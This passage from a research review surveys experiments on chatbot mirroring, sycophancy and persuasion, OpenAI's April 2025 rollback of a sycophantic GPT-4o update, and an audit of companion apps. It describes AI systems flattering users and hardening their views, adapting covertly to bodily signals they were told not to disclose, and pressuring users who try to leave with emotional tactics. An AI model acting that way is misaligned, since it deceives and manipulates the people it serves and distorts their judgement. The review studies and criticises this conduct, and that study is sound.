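The participants' comments make the explanation more believable, though. Among those whose chatbot both agreed with them and complimented them, 26 were sceptical of it, and one compared it to a "yes man". By contrast, a participant whose neutral chatbot agreed with him thought his good arguments had persuaded it, when in fact the researchers had instructed it to agree. People who make this mistake have no reason to discount the chatbot's agreement.

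This fits the idea from accommodation theory that listeners judge convergence by the motive they see behind it. Agreement looks like an attempt to please when it comes with a string of compliments, but can pass for an independent judgement without them. If the result holds up, users' suspicion will protect them best against the most obvious sycophancy, and less well against a chatbot that calmly tells someone she is right to resign.

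### Closeness without mirroring

Chatbots can build rapport even when mirroring is impossible. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) showed this in two overlapping experiments with 492 German students. Each student exchanged written answers to a series of questions with a partner of the same gender. Some pairs answered small-talk questions, while others discussed more personal matters, such as their most treasured memory.

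The researchers had collected all the partners' answers in advance, some from other students and some from PaLM 2, an older Google model that had generated six student characters. A virtual waiting room and random pauses made the exchange seem live. What participants wrote could not affect the answers they received, so their partners could not echo their words, style or opinions. Any resemblance was a coincidence or came from both sides answering the same question.

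Participants nevertheless felt closer to their partners afterwards. They rated closeness by choosing one of nine pictures of two increasingly overlapping circles. Among those who believed that their partner was human, closeness rose by about 1.2 steps with the model's answers and 1.1 with the students'. After the personal questions, participants felt closer to the model's characters (4.48) than to the real students (3.85). After small talk, they felt closer to the students, but the difference was not statistically significant.

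Kleinert and colleagues attribute the model's advantage to self-disclosure. Its answers to the personal questions contained more words about the self, emotions and other people, and participants felt closer to partners who used more of these words (a correlation of 0.24). The personal memories the model shared were invented. Participants also used more such words when their partner did, so in this experiment the people did the mirroring.

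Self-disclosure is a reasonable but unproven explanation. The researchers didn't vary it independently, and the answers to the personal questions came from only six students and six invented characters, who may have differed in other ways. The students may also have been more guarded than a model inventing a character, because they wrote their answers believing that someone in the same room would read them.

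Believing that the partner was human also increased closeness. Participants who thought they were talking to an AI rated closeness at 3.72 on average, compared with 4.17 for those who thought they were talking to a person, although both groups saw the same answers. Those who thought they were talking to an AI also wrote less, which may mean they were less interested. Even so, their closeness rose by about one point over the conversation. The model's advantage over human partners did not differ significantly between the two labels (p = 0.155), so the experiment didn't establish the claim in the paper's full title that AI outperforms humans "only when labelled as human".

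The researchers had also planned to measure trust with a game in which participants could send money to their partner. Nearly half the participants sent the maximum, which left too little variation for a useful analysis. The experiment therefore shows that people can feel close to a partner who isn't responding to them, but it doesn't show whether they would trust that partner.

In a mock matchmaking exercise reported in *10 Questions to Fall in Love with A Chatbot* (Szczuka, Mühl and colleagues, 2026), 307 people read ten answers from a potential partner's dating profile. A language model had written all the answers, but some participants thought the partner was human and others thought it was an AI. Whether the partner was labelled human or AI had no significant effect. Closeness and romantic interest depended more on how good and how human the answers seemed. Participants judged these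 qualities themselves, so those who liked the partner may have rated the writing more generously.

The two results on labels can be reconciled. The difference Kleinert and colleagues found was only about a quarter of a standard deviation, and a study of 307 people, split evenly between two labels, would miss an effect that size about four times in ten. Reading a dating profile is also more passive than exchanging answers, so people reading one had less opportunity to lose interest in a partner they thought was artificial.

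A chatbot's warmth seems to affect how close users feel to it more than the subject of the conversation does. *Psychologists pinpoint the conversational mechanisms that help humans bond with AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes two experiments in Italy by Alessia Telari and colleagues. In the first, 163 people chatted freely for eight minutes, and those whose chatbot had instructions to be warm and empathetic felt closer to it than those who had a factual or default version. In the second, with 158 people, deep questions increased closeness only indirectly, by leading people to share more about themselves, which gave the chatbot more chances to be supportive.

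Warmth and mirroring are hard to separate in such a conversation, because a supportive reply to a sad message usually acknowledges the sadness and often restates its cause. Some of the benefit of warmth might therefore come from mirroring the user's mood or words. The experiments can't settle this because they changed the chatbot's whole manner at once. A useful follow-up would compare equally warm replies that do and don't reuse the user's wording.

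Spending time with a chatbot may also make people feel closer to it. In the five-day study by Akbulut and colleagues, closeness rose by about 0.15 points a day in every group, including the one that used a chatbot without memory. Everyone used a chatbot every day, so the study could not compare them with people who didn't. But if five days of use can build closeness even with a chatbot that has no memory, a user's attachment is poor evidence that mirroring caused it.

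Giving users some control might also help, though the evidence is weaker. In Brandt and Wang's study, participants who designed a picture for their chatbot by describing it reported more rapport than those who chose a ready-made one (3.96 against 3.53 out of 5). Neither group differed significantly from participants who had no picture, so it might be that choosing a ready-made picture lowered rapport, not that designing one raised it.

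### The main experiments compared

The experiments that didn't involve mirroring are included because they show what else can produce closeness.

| Experiment | Design | Level mirrored | Outcome | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Castiello and colleagues, third experiment | 100 people, each with two chatbots | Personality, from a questionnaire | Closer to the mirroring version than to its opposite (d = 0.57) | The mirroring version was also more positive, and there was no ordinary chatbot |
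| Brandt and Wang | 162 people, one ten-minute chat | Style, updated every turn | Less satisfying and seemingly less adaptive than a steady style; no significant difference in rapport or trust | Average style matching was the same in both groups |
| Sun and Wang | 224 people, one chat about self-driving cars | Views, with or without compliments | Agreement seemed more authentic from a neutral chatbot and less so from a complimentary one | The evidence on trust is indirect |
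| Akbulut and colleagues | 992 people, five daily chats | None directly; replies tailored to facts about the user | No significant difference in closeness | Tailoring is not the same as imitation |
| Kleinert and colleagues | 492 people, answers written in advance | None | Closer to AI than to human partners after personal questions, if both seemed human; less close when told the partner was an AI | Self-disclosure was not varied independently |
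| Szczuka and colleagues | 307 people, dating profiles written in advance | None | No significant effect of a human or AI label; perceived quality and human-likeness mattered | Liking the partner may have improved ratings of the answers |
| Telari and colleagues, reported by Dolan | 163 and 158 people, one chat each | None directly; warm replies may echo mood | Closer to a warm, empathetic chatbot | Warmth and mirroring may overlap |

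## Experiments on whether mirroring changes opinions and decisions

Chatbots can shift people's opinions in a ten-minute conversation, but there is little evidence that copying a user's style makes a chatbot more persuasive. Agreeing with users has clearer effects. In several experiments, people were more confident after talking to a chatbot that took their side than after talking to one that challenged them. But an ordinary chatbot that mildly favours the user's side can still leave people less committed to their first inclination than if they had received no advice.

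Moving someone to a new view is different from hardening the view they already hold. Suppose two people rate a policy at 3 and 7 on a scale from 0 to 10. A chatbot that argues against the policy might move them to 2 and 6, while one that agrees with each person might move them to 2 and 8. The average would then still be 5, so a researcher who looked only at the average would miss the change. Hardening appears as a wider gap between the two people or as greater certainty. A chatbot that mirrors a user's view offers no new one, so it is more likely to harden the user's view than to change it.

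### Spoken conversations about feminism

*The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) measured persuasion and sycophancy in the same conversations. The researchers asked 616 people in Britain how far feminism had gone, on a scale from 0 ("not far enough") to 10 ("too far"). Three groups then talked aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes. The researchers told one version of the model to hold that feminism had not gone far enough and another that it had gone too far, and gave the third no position. No version was told to persuade anyone. A fourth group only recorded their own views, which shows how much opinions change when people talk about the subject without a chatbot.

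Compared with that fourth group, people who talked to the "not far enough" version moved 0.96 points towards that position, and people who talked to the "too far" version moved 0.38 points towards "too far". The version with no assigned position also moved people 0.37 points towards "not far enough", probably because the model leans that way by default. Echoing users' own views would not by itself explain this shift in one direction.

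The "not far enough" version had its largest effect on people who disagreed with it. They moved toward its position instead of hardening against it, and each additional point of initial disagreement went with about 0.25 points more movement. Part of this pattern may be because people already near the "not far enough" end had little room to move.

To measure sycophancy, the researchers had another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, read the 452 transcripts and judge whether GPT-4o had reinforced the user's opinion without really challenging it. GPT-4o did so in 98% of conversations when it had no assigned position and in 87% of those with either of the other two versions. After sycophantic conversations, people felt better, thought the chatbot shared more of their views and found it more persuasive. But after accounting for their starting opinions and the version they used, their final opinions differed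 from those of other participants by only −0.05 points, with a standard error of 0.25.

Frantzi and colleagues think this challenges the idea that sycophancy is a main tool of persuasion, but it is weak evidence that sycophancy has no effect. The researchers did not assign sycophancy at random, so the sycophantic conversations may have differed in other ways, such as how firmly the user argued. Sycophancy also hardly varied. If the three groups were about the same size, only around 40 of the 452 conversations lacked it, and only about three of those came from the version with no assigned position. The 95% confidence interval is therefore wide, from about −0.54 to 0.44, and includes an effect as large as the whole influence of the "too far" version.

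Opposite effects could also cancel out, leaving an average effect close to zero. If sycophancy made each version more persuasive, it would lower the ratings of people who talked to the "not far enough" version and raise the ratings of those who talked to the "too far" version. If it strengthened people's existing views, it would move the ratings of feminists and their opponents in opposite directions.

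A better test of hardening is whether the effect of sycophancy depended on a person's starting opinion. If sycophancy hardened opinions, it would raise high ratings and lower low ones, and the coefficient for this interaction would be positive. Frantzi and colleagues estimated it at −0.13 (standard error 0.09), with an interval from about −0.31 to 0.05. At the top of that interval, sycophancy would widen the gap between two people who started six points apart by only 0.3 points. This test is more informative than the average, but it relies on the same 40 or so conversations for comparison.

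The researchers also defined sycophancy more broadly than view mirroring. A conversation could count as sycophantic even when the model disagreed with the user, if it softened or deflected its objections so much that the user's view went unchallenged. For example, a model arguing that feminism had gone too far could be sycophantic towards a feminist if it kept hedging and changing the subject. The result is therefore weak evidence about what happens when a chatbot simply adopts a user's opinion.

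The content of the model's arguments seems to have mattered more than how agreeable it was. It introduced new facts or examples in 98% of the "not far enough" conversations and 88% of the "too far" ones. The "too far" version also engaged with the stated reasons of only 24.5% of users who disagreed with it, compared with 91.7% of those who agreed. One version moved opinions more than twice as far as the other, yet people found the two about equally persuasive. Users' own reports are therefore a poor measure of whether a chatbot has persuaded them.

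### Matching the user's language

Few experiments vary a message's style and measure how that changes its influence. *A Match Made in Language* (2026) tested whether teenagers prefer health messages written in a style like their own. The researchers built language profiles from WhatsApp conversations donated by 191 Dutch teenagers aged 13 to 15. Each teenager compared 22 pairs of Instagram-style messages. The two messages in a pair differed in how closely they matched the teenager's use of one category of words.

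The study found inconclusive evidence on whether the teenagers preferred the closer match, and moderate evidence that matching did not make the messages seem more effective. The teenagers consistently preferred positive messages with simple words, whatever their own style. However, changing one category of words at a time is a weak form of matching, and the researchers acknowledge that they may have given up some strength for a clearer test. The study also used fixed messages rather than conversations, and the teenagers only judged how effective the messages seemed.

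In Buckley McMahon's debate experiment, 20 participants each held six five-minute debates with a chatbot based on GPT-4o mini, on statements such as "21 should be the legal driving age worldwide". The chatbot matched the participant's style in three of the debates and argued against the participant in all six. Opinions moved towards the chatbot by an average of 7.2 points when it did not match the participant's style and 5.7 points when it did, a difference that was nowhere near significant (p = 0.97). With so few participants, the experiment is best treated as a pilot.

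The two versions differed less in style than intended. Buckley McMahon told the matching version to aim for a language style matching score of 0.80 and the mismatching version to aim for 0.25, but they averaged 0.58 and 0.52. They differed much more in vocabulary, with the matching version repeating about twice as many of the participant's words. The mismatching version could also take on the persona of an analyst or policy adviser, which may have made it sound more expert. Having to reuse the participant's vocabulary may have left the matching version with less room to make new arguments.

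This last problem could affect real products too. A chatbot that sticks closely to its user's words may be easy to follow but add little. Participants did find the matching version's arguments easier to understand (4.0 against 3.2 out of 5) and less demanding. Five participants moved away from the mismatching version's position on average, while only one moved away from the matching version's. Matching might therefore make people less likely to move away from the chatbot's position without making them more likely to move toward it, but 20 people are too few to tell.

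A chatbot's style can also change how people see it without changing what they do. In *The Bots of Persuasion*, Genç, Gu and colleagues (2026) had 360 people talk to one of eight chatbots about giving to charity. Each chatbot sounded optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and emotional or rational. These combinations had no significant overall effect on donations. People trusted the pessimistic chatbots less and thought them less competent, yet tended to give more after talking to them. None of the chatbots matched its style to the user, so the study didn't test mirroring, but it is another reason not to assume that people are more influenced by a chatbot they like.

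### Hidden adaptation to heart rate and pupil size

A chatbot can use physical signals, as well as a user's words, to judge their mood. In *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), 24 people wore a virtual reality headset that could record their heart rate and pupil size. Each person had four spoken conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against an opinion they held. In two of the conversations, the software gave the model the readings and instructions to infer the person's state, choose a suitable tone and not mention the signals. The participants learned about the sensing only halfway through.

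People moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with the readings and 12 of 46 without them. The readings were associated with an average of 0.57 points more movement towards the chatbot's position on a seven-point scale (confidence interval 0.06 to 1.07). People moved further away from its position in six conversations with the readings and six without. If the effect is real, the adaptation persuaded some people without increasing the number who moved away.

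Whenever the model received the bodily readings, it also received extra instructions about tone, so the experiment does not show that the readings themselves made the difference. In a small preliminary test, judges saw signs of emotional adaptation in nearly all replies when the model had both the readings and the instructions, in 15% when it had only the instructions, and in 3% when it had only the readings. This suggests that the readings contributed to the adaptation, but the test did not measure persuasion. With the readings, the model also asked fewer questions and had slightly shorter conversations, so it may have persuaded people by being more assertive.

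A chatbot can also adapt to a user without mirroring them. For example, it might reply in a calm voice when the user's heart is racing. The experiment is still relevant because it tested whether a chatbot can gain influence by secretly reading a person's state. Before people knew about the sensing, they rated the chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive when it had the readings. After they knew, the difference was only 0.33 points. There was no clear evidence that the readings' effect on people's opinions also shrank, but a study of 24 people could easily miss such a change. The disclosure always came halfway through, so its effect cannot be separated from that of people getting tired of the task or used to it.

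### Tailoring arguments to the person

Tailored persuasion uses information about a person to choose arguments likely to persuade them. Like mirroring, it makes a chatbot respond differently to different people, but a tailored argument can oppose the person's view.

Larger experiments on tailoring have had mixed results. Wei and colleagues summarise research in which messages tailored to people's personalities or values did better than generic ones, and in which GPT-4 beat human debaters when it had basic demographic information about its opponents. But other large studies found that tailoring added little to a strong generic prompt, perhaps because a good argument works on many kinds of people. These studies are more relevant here than the debate result, because a contest between a machine and a human cannot by itself show how much the personal information contributed.

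Shared values may matter more than shared demographics. Frantzi and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model with its own opinions was more persuasive when its values matched the user's, while a mismatch sometimes moved people away from its position. A chatbot might therefore change a user's mind by first agreeing with her about fairness or family, then using that agreement to argue for a policy she opposes. But it would need a position of its own, and many chatbots give up their positions easily.

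### When the chatbot changes sides

Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond One-Way Influence*, examined how an argument affects both sides. They recruited 266 Americans and gave each person one of 50 controversial topics, such as whether schools should encourage parents to track their children by GPS. Two groups debated their topics for at least ten minutes with a version of GPT-4o assigned to oppose them. For one of these groups, the model also had a profile listing each person's age, education, occupation, outlook and written opinion. A third group read a fixed statement opposing their view and could look things up online.

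The model's ratings changed more than people's did. On a five-point scale, people's ratings changed by an average of 0.75 points after reading the statement, 0.87 after debating the ordinary chatbot and 0.93 after debating the one with a profile. Neither chatbot's effect differed significantly from the statement's. The researchers also had the model rate its own position based on the conversation, and this rating changed by 1.19 points without a profile and 1.48 with one. The average gap between the ordinary chatbot and its users shrank from 3.46 points to 1.71.

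Jiang and colleagues measured the size of each person's change and ignored its direction, so the averages do not show which way people moved. Someone who went from 4 to 5 counts the same as someone who went from 4 to 3. If the chatbot won over some people and hardened others, both would raise the average. A separate count gives some idea of direction. In the 84 debates with the ordinary chatbot, the model's change accounted for most of the narrowing of the gap in 44, and the person's change did in 22. Some people therefore moved towards the chatbot's position, even though the group as a whole changed little more than the people who read a statement.

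The profile probably made little difference to people's opinions, which changed by only 0.06 points more when the model had one. Six people who debated the version with a profile moved so far that they and the model swapped sides, compared with one who debated the ordinary version, but these numbers are too small to support a firm conclusion. Even the model's larger movement would not be clearly significant, judging by how widely the results varied.

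The more important result for mirroring is that a chatbot told to oppose its users ended up close to neutral. If someone argues with a chatbot to test an opinion and it gradually gives way, the test is weaker, and she may conclude that her arguments were good enough to win. Participants noticed that the gap between their views and the chatbot's had narrowed, but they underestimated by how much. The experiment did not measure whether the chatbot's shift made participants surer of their views, so it shows only how that could happen.

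### Advice that takes the user's side

The clearest effects of agreement come from experiments about quarrels. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) report three such experiments, with 2,405 participants in total. In the first two, participants imagined being someone whom most users of a Reddit forum had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute. They then read a reply that either endorsed their behaviour or agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past with a chatbot over eight turns. The researchers set the chatbot either to endorse people's behaviour about as often as leading commercial models do, or to disapprove of it.

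In all three experiments, people who got the endorsement felt more strongly that they were in the right and were less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. For real conflicts, they rated themselves 1.04 points higher on a seven-point scale of being in the right and 0.49 points lower on willingness to make repairs. The differences were larger for imagined conflicts, at up to 2.04 and 1.45 points. When people wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received an endorsement.

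The first experiment also varied the tone of the replies. Some were warm, informal and human-sounding, while others were neutral and machine-like. Tone had no significant effect on how right people felt or how willing they were to make repairs. Taking the person's side affected both, and tone did not change that effect. However, the warm replies did not copy each person's own style, so the experiment does not rule out an additional effect of matching it.

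In the second experiment, some participants thought a person had written the reply and others thought an AI had. The first group trusted the source more, but the endorsement influenced both groups about equally. Trust alone therefore doesn't explain the effect, although people who saw the adviser as more objective were more affected by the endorsement. Participants often described the sycophantic model as "objective" or "fair" when it had only repeated their own view.

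These experiments have no neutral comparison. One group got approval and the other got disapproval, so the difference between them combines any effects of the two. Suppose people would rate themselves at 4.5 without advice, 5 after approval and 4 after disapproval. The difference between the groups is one point, but approval accounts for only half of it. Cheng and colleagues tried neutral replies but found that people often took them as approval. A group that received no reply would have provided the missing comparison.

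The researchers also deliberately asked for ambiguous conflicts with fairly low stakes, so that people's beliefs could change and the conversations would cause little distress, as they explain in an earlier version of the paper (2025). The effects might be smaller for someone who is certain about a quarrel, and more harmful where more is at stake, such as in a marriage or a job. The letters are closer to behaviour than a rating is, but the researchers did not follow people to see whether they apologised in real life.

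One likely reason for the effect is that the sycophantic replies less often mentioned the other person in the dispute or considered their perspective. If so, the chatbot hardened people's views partly by giving them a selective picture. An adviser could do this in any tone and without giving compliments.

### One-sided facts and political views

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, report three experiments on political opinions that bear on this explanation, with a total of 3,285 people. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, the first concerned gun control and used GPT-4o. One group talked to an ordinary version, another to one told to affirm their perspective and a third to one told to question it. A fourth group talked to a chatbot about owning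 cats and dogs, a neutral comparison that the experiments on quarrels lacked. The second experiment used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

Brief conversations with the sycophantic versions made people's views more extreme and increased their certainty, while the disagreeable versions had the opposite effect. People saw the sycophantic versions as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. Together with the participants who called their adviser objective, this suggests that people are poor at noticing bias in their own favour.

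In the third experiment, some chatbots supported or challenged people with facts, while others just praised or disagreed with them. The effect on extremity and certainty came mainly from the one-sided facts, while validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. This fits the feminism experiment, in which sycophancy was associated with how people felt but not with how their opinions changed. It also suggests that if an office worker says she wants to quit, "That sounds awful" may do less to harden her view than a list of five good reasons to leave.

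People can become more confident in this way without making a logical error. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, tested 557 people on a classic puzzle in which they try to work out a hidden rule. A chatbot gave some people feedback that confirmed their guess, gave others feedback that could disprove it, and answered a third group in its default way. If the hidden rule is "any three rising numbers" and someone guesses "rising even numbers", examples such as 4, 6, 8 and 10, 12, 14 fit both rules. She could see dozens of them and become more confident without getting closer to the answer. She would need an example such as 3, 5, 9 to see that her guess was too narrow. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, cite the experiment as evidence that using AI may strengthen people's tendency to look for confirmation.

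The political experiments do not show that ordinary chatbots harden views. Conlon and Schwardmann note that in the study by Rathje and colleagues, standard models had no detectable effect on political attitudes, and the shifts came from models explicitly told to be sycophantic or to disagree. They also note that opinions on self-driving cars barely changed in Sun and Wang's experiment, so a chatbot may gain people's trust by agreeing with them without changing what they think.

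### An ordinary chatbot compared with no advice

Conlon and Schwardmann ran the broadest test of whether a normally sycophantic chatbot pushes people further in the direction they already lean. They gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest money, how much to give to a stranger and what the stock market would do. Each person first said which way they were leaning. They then either made the decision without advice, talked to an ordinary chatbot, or talked to a version told to be more sycophantic. For each decision, the researchers calculated

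polarisation = average choice of people leaning up − average choice of people leaning down

If the chatbot hardened people's inclinations, this gap should be wider among those who talked to it than among those who got no advice.

The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. It gave 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it, and it was more agreeable than disagreeable in all 30 tasks. Yet the gap was 0.22 standard deviations narrower among people who talked to it. The gap was significantly narrower in ten tasks and significantly wider in only one. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82% had predicted that the chatbot would widen the gap.

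The gap narrowed less with the more sycophantic version, but it was not significantly wider than without advice, probably because even a biased adviser can mention something a person had not considered. The ordinary chatbot made people slightly more accurate in tasks with correct answers, by 0.12 standard deviations, and more confident in their decisions across all types of task. Greater confidence therefore does not always mean that people's views have hardened, because they may be surer after advice that improved their answer or moved them away from their first inclination.

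These results are compatible with the experiments on quarrels because the comparisons are different. Cheng and colleagues compared a chatbot that approved with one that disapproved, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared a somewhat biased chatbot with no chatbot. Someone could learn more from a biased chatbot than from thinking alone, and still learn less than from a chatbot that told her she was wrong. The smaller benefit from the more sycophantic version is consistent with this.

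The subject of the conversation probably matters too. A person deciding how to invest a small sum has little pride at stake, and a chatbot can help by explaining the risks. Someone describing a quarrel has usually told the chatbot only their own side, so it has few facts to correct them with. Conlon and Schwardmann found similar results for moral and non-moral tasks, which counts against a simple division between money and morals, but none of their tasks involved a grievance against someone the participant knew. Repeating the live experiment on real conflicts, with a group that got no advice, would show whether an ordinary chatbot makes people more stubborn in a quarrel or merely fails to make them less so.

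Nearly all of these experiments measured opinions or decisions right after a single conversation. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, a working paper by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, is an exception. It reports five experiments with 3,075 people, including one experiment that lasted three weeks. The researchers found that sycophantic chatbots changed how people approached their closest relationships. A chatbot that always takes a user's side might therefore affect whom she asks for advice, even if no single answer changes her mind.

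## What is seen in products in use and in reported cases of harm

In everyday use, people return to the same chatbot for weeks, tell it about themselves and sometimes become attached to it, which short experiments rarely capture. Tests on saved conversations show that stored details about a user can make a chatbot more agreeable, and audits show that some companion apps pressure people who try to leave. Psychiatrists and families have described cases in which a chatbot seemed to reinforce someone's delusions or despair. This evidence is closer to ordinary life than most of the experiments, but it is usually worse at establishing causes and does not show how often serious harm occurs.

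### Two weeks of ordinary questions

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* tested whether chatbots agree with people more when they have information about them. Thirty-eight students at American colleges spent two weeks putting their everyday questions to a chatbot running on GPT-4.1 Mini. Each student sent an average of 90 messages in one continuous conversation. The researchers, from Penn State and MIT, then asked five models new questions, with and without the saved conversations, and compared each model's answers. The students used only one model, although Penn State's *AI-powered chatbots can become too agreeable over time, researchers report* gives the impression that they talked to all five.

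To measure agreement, the researchers took ten personal conflicts in which a Reddit forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong. They rewrote each one so that it could have come from any student and ended with a question such as "Was I wrong?". They counted a reply as sycophantic if it gave no hint that the person had done something wrong. GPT-4o classified the replies and matched the majority verdict of three human judges on 81.5% of a sample.

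The researchers also gave the models a short profile of each student, which a model had extracted from the saved conversation. The table shows the share of sycophantic replies without any background, and the change in percentage points with each kind of background.

| Model | No background | With the student's conversation | With a profile of the student |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
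| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | no significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

In three models, the profile had a much larger effect than the whole conversation it came from. Adding a profile raised the share of cases in which Gemini sided with the user from under a third to about three-quarters. But the profile came with an instruction to personalise the reply, and the researchers suspect this instruction mattered more than the information about the student.

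Some of the increase had nothing to do with the student. Machine-written conversations about facts and writing tasks raised sycophancy by 15 points in Llama, 9 in Gemini and 5 in GPT-4.1 Mini. In GPT-4.1 Mini, this was as large as the effect of the student's own conversation. A lot of earlier text alone seems to make some models more agreeable. The Llama figures are the least reliable because the researchers had to leave out the 38% of students' conversations for which that model produced gibberish.

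The students judged view mirroring themselves. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini each explained possible government policies on topics such as abortion, immigration and taxes, and the students rated how close each explanation was to their own politics on a four-point scale. Having the student's conversation made no significant difference on average, but it did when the model could work out the student's politics. Students who considered the model's guess about their politics very accurate rated its explanations closer to their own views than students for whom the model had made no guess, by about 0.4 points with Claude and 0.24 with GPT-4.1 Mini. Part of this link may come from students who rate everything generously, because they would give higher ratings to both the guess and the explanations.

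These results suggest that agreement and view mirroring have different triggers. Almost any background can make a model more agreeable, but it can mirror someone's politics only if the conversation reveals them.

The study does not show that chatbots grow more agreeable the longer people use them, because it did not compare the start of the two weeks with the end. The students did not write the conflicts, so nobody received bad advice about their own life. GPT-5.1's results are encouraging, but two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, were often sycophantic under an ordinary system prompt in the FIGS tests described earlier.

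### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of sycophancy in a widely used product began on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI started releasing an update to GPT-4o. GPT-4o was then the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced their negative emotions. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes uncritical praise for almost any idea and users' reports that the model had supported delusions and destructive plans.

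OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial separately, including new ways of using memory and fresher data. It had also added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from a few days earlier, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

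The company's tests before release missed the problem. The model did well on the standard evaluations, but none of them measured sycophancy, and the company's ongoing research on mirroring and emotional reliance was not yet part of the release process. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but users in a small trial seemed to like the new version, and OpenAI gave their reaction more weight than the testers' doubts.

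By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

The trial is the most informative part of this episode because a company that relies on users' approval will find nothing wrong with a sycophantic model if users like it. This fits the experiments in which people considered a chatbot that agreed with them to be objective. But OpenAI was explaining its own mistake, and it gave no figures that an outsider could check. Its account describes how the model behaved but does not show whether anyone acted differently as a result.

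Making a chatbot less warm can upset people too. Harvard Gazette's *Chatbot attachment issues* (2026) describes a study in which Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues analysed 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after two updates. One was the August 2025 release of GPT-5, which users reportedly found colder and less sycophantic than its predecessor. The other was the February 2023 removal of erotic role-play from the companion app Replika. The share of negative posts rose from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT forum and from 13% to 38% on the Replika forum. Some users wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else".

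People who post about a chatbot on Reddit are probably more attached to it than most users. Both updates also removed features people enjoyed, so some of the anger may be ordinary annoyance at losing them. The posts do show that some people become attached even to a general-purpose assistant, but not whether mirroring caused the attachment.

### How companion apps respond to a goodbye

Companion apps, which offer chatbots for friendship, romance or emotional support, often earn money from subscriptions, purchases or advertising, which gives them a reason to keep people talking. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined what six popular apps did when a user tried to leave. In 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a chatbot and then sent a goodbye from a prepared list.

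In five of the apps, 37.4% of replies used at least one tactic that the researchers considered emotionally manipulative. The share was 59% in PolyBuzz, 57% in Talkie, 31% in Replika, 26.5% in Character.ai and 13.5% in Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing, produced no such replies. The differences suggest that companies can avoid this behaviour.

The most common tactic, used in about a third of the manipulative replies, was to protest that the user was leaving too soon. A friend might say "You're leaving already?", so some readers would count fewer replies as manipulative. Others would be harder to defend, such as replies in which the chatbot claimed to exist only for the user or described grabbing them by the arm. Two of the researchers classified the replies and agreed almost perfectly. The paper's summary refers to "real farewells", but no real users took part in the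 audit. The researchers found that only about 12% to 23% of people's conversations with Flourish, with an older chatbot called Cleverbot and with a companion in an earlier study of loneliness contained a goodbye, so many conversations would never trigger such a reply.

De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the tactics work by having 1,161 people talk to a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion gave one of six replies, and people could leave or stay for up to ten more minutes.

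| Reply to the goodbye | Average further time | Average further messages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wishes the user a peaceful day | 16 seconds | 0.23 |
| Begs the user not to leave because it needs them | 42 seconds | 0.93 |
| Protests that they are leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 0.98 |
| Complains that it did not get an answer | 55 seconds | 1.46 |
| Pretends to hold them back physically | 63 seconds | 1.59 |
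| Says it wants to tell them one more thing | 98 seconds | 3.60 |

When a chatbot answered a goodbye by saying there was one more thing, people sent over 15 times as many messages as those who got a friendly goodbye. The ratio is so large partly because hardly anyone writes again after a friendly goodbye. The extra time came to less than a minute and a half. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people kept writing after a manipulative reply. Many were being polite, and in three-quarters of the conversations the person said again that they were leaving, so staying did not mean that the chatbot had changed their mind.

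The friendly goodbye was also the only reply that did not invite a response. A harmless question, such as what the person was doing that evening, might have kept people talking too. The experiment did not test one, so it cannot separate the effect of emotional pressure from the effect of leaving the conversation open.

Rapport does not seem to have been necessary. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the promise of one more thing worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen. It made people more curious, but did not make continuing the conversation seem more enjoyable to them. But ten extra minutes may be too little to build much of a bond, and a plea such as "I need you" might work better on someone who has used the app for months.

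The promise of one more thing kept people longest and put them off least. When 1,137 people read a short exchange and imagined being the user, the needy and coercive replies made them much more inclined to give up the app. The promise of one more thing did not, although they still rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. A company that tracks only complaints and cancellations might therefore see no reason to remove it.

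None of these replies mirrors the user, because a chatbot mirroring a goodbye would say goodbye too. The audit shows companion apps using the appearance of a relationship to keep people talking, whatever created that appearance.

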